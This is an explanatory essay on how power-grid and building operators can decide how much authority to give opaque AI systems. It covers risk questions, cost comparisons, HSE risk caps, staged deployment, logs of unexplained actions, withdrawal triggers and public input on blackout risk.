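1. How bad is the worst credible outcome? An outcome is credible if the equipment and the AI's permissions allow it, even if the AI seems unlikely to cause it. Stewart and colleagues suggest rating the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment and financial loss up to bankruptcy, among other harms. A late or missing answer can do as much harm as a wrong one.
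2. Can staff undo it? They can restart a server in minutes, but they may wait months to replace a burnt-out transformer.
3. Is there time to intervene? Staff need time to notice the problem and choose a remedy, and the remedy needs time to work.
4. Can somebody check the output more cheaply than the AI produces it? Software can quickly check a schedule against written limits, but nobody can check tomorrow's demand until tomorrow. CSIS warns that black boxes make it hard to verify a tool's output before a system-wide change.
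5. Is the fallback independent? It isn't if it shares a thermometer, a grid model or a network connection with the AI.
6. Could many sites fail together? They could if they run the same software, install the same update or respond to the same price.

The operator can go straight to comparing costs if the worst outcome is minor, staff can undo it, and the sites would fail separately. If the worst outcome is severe, something other than the AI has to prevent it, such as a person with enough time to intervene, a check before the action takes effect, or an independent fallback. Where none of these exists, the operator should limit the AI to advice or use a conventional controller that engineers can analyse.

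### What understanding is worth

For ordinary mistakes, the operator can compare systems by calculating:

net yearly value = benefit − (bad decisions × share not caught × cost of each)

In this invented example, each bad decision that nobody catches costs $1 million:

| | Readable model | Opaque model | Opaque model with an enforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $2.0 million | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
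| Bad decisions a year | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Share caught | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Net yearly value | $1.6 million | $1.4 million | $2.3 million |

The opaque model earns more and makes fewer mistakes than the readable one, but without a limit it is worth less because staff understand it less and miss more of its mistakes. An explanation tool that raised the share they catch from 60 to 90 percent would be worth $0.9 million a year. If the tool instead made staff more trusting and the share fell to 40 percent, it would cost the operator $0.6 million a year.

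The enforced limit catches as many mistakes as the readable model's users do, without anyone having to understand the opaque model. Adding a limit to the readable model as well could raise its value to at most $2.0 million. But limits also block some good actions. If blocking them cost more than $0.7 million a year, the readable model without a limit would again be the better choice.

Without a limit, the two models are worth the same if staff catch two-thirds of the opaque model's mistakes. The choice could depend on whether they catch 60 percent or 70 percent, and the operator can't tell which from three real mistakes a year. It could plant mistakes in simulated shifts. About 90 planted mistakes would be enough to estimate the share that staff catch to within roughly ten percentage points, although staff who expect planted mistakes may be more alert than usual.

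### A cap for disasters

The comparison fails for rare disasters because the operator can't measure their probability, and anyone can get the answer they want by choosing one. Suppose the AI could also cause a $5 billion blackout. One such blackout every 1,000 years would add $5 million a year to the expected cost, more than twice the value of the best option in the table, while one every 100,000 years would add only $50,000. By the rule of three, the operator would need 3,000 years without such a blackout to show that the rate is below one in 1,000 years.

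The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has a way of dealing with such risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) points out that comparing costs with benefits puts no upper bound on risk, and holds that society finds some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits. It suggests these boundaries:

| Risk | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
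| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of either: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1 million |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more: intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

Between the upper and lower boundaries, a company must keep reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of ten, so a company near the upper boundary might have to spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the 2001 framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

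HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the 50-death figure applies directly only to major industrial installations. The figures cover only deaths, so someone would have to set a separate cap for blackouts, perhaps in dollars or hours without power.

An operator that caps the risk of an accident still has to estimate its probability, but it can base much of the estimate on equipment outside the AI. Suppose the cap is 1 in 5,000 a year. The operator could assume that the AI attempts the dangerous action once a year, which a trial of a few years can check, at least for familiar conditions. The protection around the AI can then fail at most once in 5,000 attempts. Two independent protective devices that each fail once in 100 attempts would both fail once in 10,000, which meets the cap. But if both rely on the same sensor, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts, the sensor's failures alone would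 put the risk above the cap.

### Six applications

A typical operator might answer the six questions as follows:

| | Worst credible outcome | Can staff undo it? | Time to intervene | Cheap check? | Independent fallback? | Could sites fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Too little power at the peak | Partly, with reserves | Hours | No | An older forecasting method | One forecast serves the region |
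| Cooling settings | Overheated servers | Usually | Minutes | Partly | A thermostat | Only if they share software |
| Job scheduling | Delayed jobs, idle machines | Mostly | Minutes or hours | Yes | The previous rule | Yes, after a fleet-wide update |
| Voltage control | Damaged equipment, local outage | Not always | Seconds | Partly | Regulators with fixed rules | Devices on one line interact |
| Emergency trip | Fire or spreading blackout | No | None | No | Only for missed trips | Yes |
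| Agent with switching rights | A crew electrocuted | No | Minutes or hours | For overloads only | Partly | Yes |

A tested black box is reasonable for a load forecast, because staff can measure its past error at each hour and hold enough reserve to cover that error. With ERCOT's forecast for flexible loads, that would mean extra reserve between 4 and 7 p.m. If a dispatch program acts on the forecast automatically, the operator should also have software reject any forecast that differs greatly from a simpler method's.

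Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) write in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that cooling failures usually waste energy, cause discomfort or wear out equipment. They say dangerous failures are rare because buildings change temperature slowly and safety interlocks block the worst states. Their account draws on experience in two projects rather than a formal study. It supports using an opaque controller with an independent thermostat. The thermostat matters more in a data centre, where servers can overheat quickly.

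Zech and colleagues consider explanations necessary for adoption, because building managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort and will disable a system they don't trust. An opaque controller that could save $100,000 a year saves only $50,000 if it is off half the time. A readable controller that saves $80,000 and stays on would be worth more.

In job scheduling, an opaque model can safely rank machines that ordinary software has already checked. Operators should still look for a readable rule first, since Google's experience suggests they may lose little or nothing by using one. The main danger is that a bad update could slow the whole fleet at once, so engineers should try each new version on a small share of the machines first.

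Voltage control is easier to make safe if the operator separates slow decisions from fast ones. An opaque system could choose voltage targets every few minutes, and a power-flow program would check each target. Conventional regulators would then make rapid corrections by fixed rules. Before letting a neural network make these corrections, the operator should have a proof of stability that covers every device on the line and still holds after a nearby line trips.

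An emergency trip is harder because a fallback can make up for a missed trip but can't prevent a false one. Suppose an AI system and an ordinary relay each miss one fault in 100 and cause two false trips a year. If either can open the breaker, and their mistakes are independent, they miss only one fault in 10,000 but cause four false trips a year. If both have to agree, false trips become very rare, but together they miss about one fault in 50.

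How much opacity to accept depends on which mistake is worse. Stewart and colleagues argue that a temporary loss of power is better than a wildfire, a severe injury or a death. They cite a Utah case in which more than 800 homes lost power after a woman climbed onto a live transformer. By that reasoning, an operator might let an opaque system work alongside the ordinary relay and trip one rural line in dry, windy weather. But the operator should not let such a system trip a major transmission line, where a false trip could start a deadly blackout.

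A language-model agent with switching rights could kill someone by restoring power to a line that a crew is working on. A power-flow study wouldn't catch this mistake, because it checks for overloads, not for people on the line. Taking away the agent's permissions afterwards would keep it from acting again but wouldn't undo the harm. Stewart and colleagues note that people manually verify lockout and tagout, the practice of locking and labelling equipment so nobody can switch it on. The agent could write the switching plan and run the study, but a person should control the lock and confirm that the crew is clear. Later, the operator might let the agent carry out reversible actions from a checked list, one at a time, on lines where nobody is working.

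### Two published frameworks

Stewart and colleagues rated different uses of AI, starting from security and covering ten kinds of attack or failure, such as false sensor data or corrupted training data. They also rated the consequences of not using AI, which the six questions leave out. An operator can include those consequences by adding its present arrangement as an option in the cost comparison.

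One of the criteria Stewart and colleagues use is the effect on people's ability to reason about the grid, which treats lost understanding as a harm in itself. The cost comparison counts lost understanding only when it leads staff to miss the AI's mistakes. It omits the risk that staff who no longer understand their grid may also handle an unrelated emergency badly. Stewart and colleagues' colour-coded ratings can help an operator see where to be most careful, but they don't say how much understanding each colour requires, so the operator can't tell from them when it has done enough. They also warn that a use rated moderate in one system may be high in another.

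*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) offers a simpler rule, drawing a "bright line" between generative AI and other machine learning. The briefing comes from equipment suppliers and other specialists brought together by the International Society of Automation, but it isn't an official position of the society. Under this rule, generative AI, such as a language model, must never act alone in a system of high or medium criticality. It may advise a person, the "command broker", who makes the decision. In the least critical systems, it may take limited actions by itself. Other machine learning may act alone at every level, including in safety systems at nuclear plants.

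The briefing justifies this difference by saying that machine learning can be deterministic, and therefore testable, while generative AI is not. But determinism only means that a network gives the same output for the same input. Engineers may still not know what it will do with an input they haven't tested. Developers can also remove most of the randomness from a language model without making it easier to understand.

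In one of the briefing's own fictional examples, a machine-learning forecast is wrong, an AI assistant advises a staff member to set limits based on it, and an electric-vehicle charging station overloads the local line. The original mistake came from the kind of AI that the briefing would allow to act alone. The fictional investigators conclude that a simple check against live grid data could have prevented the outage.

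One advantage of a bright line over the six questions and the cost comparison is that a regulator can enforce it without relying on the operator's estimates, which the operator has an incentive to make look good. All of these approaches lead to much the same decision about the switching agent. They differ most over a neural network that trips lines, which the briefing could allow to act alone but Stewart and colleagues place among the uses with the most serious consequences.

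### Giving an AI system authority in stages

Stewart and colleagues advise operators to first run an AI system alongside human decision-makers for some months without letting it act. The system then recommends actions for people to approve. Once it meets set criteria, such as being right 99 percent of the time, it can act alone in specific functions.

For frequent decisions, 99 percent accuracy is a low standard, because a controller that acts every five minutes would still make about three mistakes a day. A slightly warm office and a blackout would also each count as one mistake. A better standard would limit the total harm from mistakes, allow none above a set severity, and cover a full year of weather. It should count only recommendations that somebody has checked properly, since busy staff may approve nearly everything.

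The first stage is less useful for some equipment. Zech and colleagues say it doesn't work for heating and cooling, although it did reveal some bad recommendations in Ali and colleagues' hotel trial. Simulation can't fully replace a live trial. Zech and colleagues found that early reinforcement-learning experiments looked promising in simulation but showed a larger gap than expected in a real university building. The first live trial should therefore be small, such as one room and a narrow range of temperatures.

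After that, the operator should expand one thing at a time. If it doubles the permitted range and the number of sites in the same week, and mistakes increase, engineers won't know which change caused them.

Stewart and colleagues suggest that operators can relax rule-based checks as trust in the AI grows, but also see value in keeping them as a safety net. Relaxing them is risky because the AI earned its good record while the checks were in place. If a check blocked 12 actions last year, those actions would have gone ahead without it. Even a check that blocked nothing may be needed in a future storm.

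### A log and a budget for unexplained actions

Grid companies investigate protective relays that operate wrongly. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, describes the deadlines in an earlier version of the North American rule. A company had 120 days after a breaker operated to identify whether its protection equipment had misoperated, and 60 days after finding the cause to plan a correction. If it couldn't find the cause, NERC's *Standard PRC-004-5(i)* required it to investigate at least once every two full calendar quarters until it did, or until it declared that "no cause was identified". The rules therefore already allowed some actions to go unexplained, as long as the owner had looked for the cause and recorded the result.

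An operator could keep a similar log for an AI system. For each surprising action, the log should record the inputs, the model version, the output and anything the limits changed. Engineers should accept an explanation only if changing the input they blame changes the output. Otherwise, staff could close entries in the log by inventing plausible reasons.

The operator can then set a maximum number of actions that may remain unexplained. In the earlier example, the opaque model with a limit was worth $0.7 million a year more than the readable model. At $2,000 each, 350 investigations a year would use up that advantage, so the maximum should be well below one a day. It should be zero for actions that could have led to a disaster covered by the cap, so after a single one, the AI should go back to only giving advice until engineers find the cause or change its permissions so that it can't repeat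 the action.

### When to withdraw the system

The operator should decide what would make it withdraw the system before anyone depends on it. Reasonable triggers include:

- The enforced limit or the fallback intervenes more often than an agreed number of times a month.
- Important inputs move outside the range in the training data.
- The system does worse than a simpler method for several weeks.
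- Staff catch too few planted mistakes for the system to be worth using.
- The vendor changes the model, or the grid changes significantly, and nobody has repeated the tests.

A yearly count of bad decisions is a poor trigger for withdrawing a system. Suppose one normally makes three bad decisions a year and the operator withdraws it after six. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 8 percent of years. If the true rate doubled to six a year, the count would stay below six in about 45 percent of years. Forecast errors and blocked actions happen far more often, so an operator who tracks them can detect a change sooner.

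An operator can withdraw an AI only if staff can still run the equipment themselves. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a fictional control room where staff find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and then let them control the breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. Each step seems reasonable, but by the end staff might not dare to act on a trigger for withdrawing the AI. Regular shifts without the AI would test whether the operator can switch it off in practice.

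### Who should decide when the public bears the harm

An operator can decide by itself how much wasted energy to risk, because it pays for that energy. But it has a conflict of interest in deciding how much blackout risk to accept, because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the opaque model with a limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $5 billion blackout, and the operator would pay only $200 million of the damage. The operator's expected loss is $0.2 million a year, so the opaque model is still worth $2.1 million a year to it, which is more than the readable model is worth. If everyone's losses count, the opaque model has a net cost of $2.7 million a year.

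The British risk limits came partly from public decisions. HSE based the 50-death figure on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on those sites, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE traces its guidelines on nuclear power to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B public inquiry, which said that the opinion of the public "should underlie the evaluation of risk". The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit analysis and explicit steps to find out what worries people and why.

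On a power grid, a regulator or elected body could set the cap on large outages after consulting the public. People can say how much blackout risk they will accept in return for cheaper power without understanding neural networks. The operator could then choose how to meet the cap, but it would have to show the regulator its assumptions, its tests of the fallback and its log of the AI's unexplained actions.

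A public process can be slow, and delay can cause harm. Stewart and colleagues warn, for example, that people may be slower to find a fallen line in fire season without AI. The regulator should therefore ask for estimates of the risk to the public with and without the AI, and hold both to the same standard of evidence.
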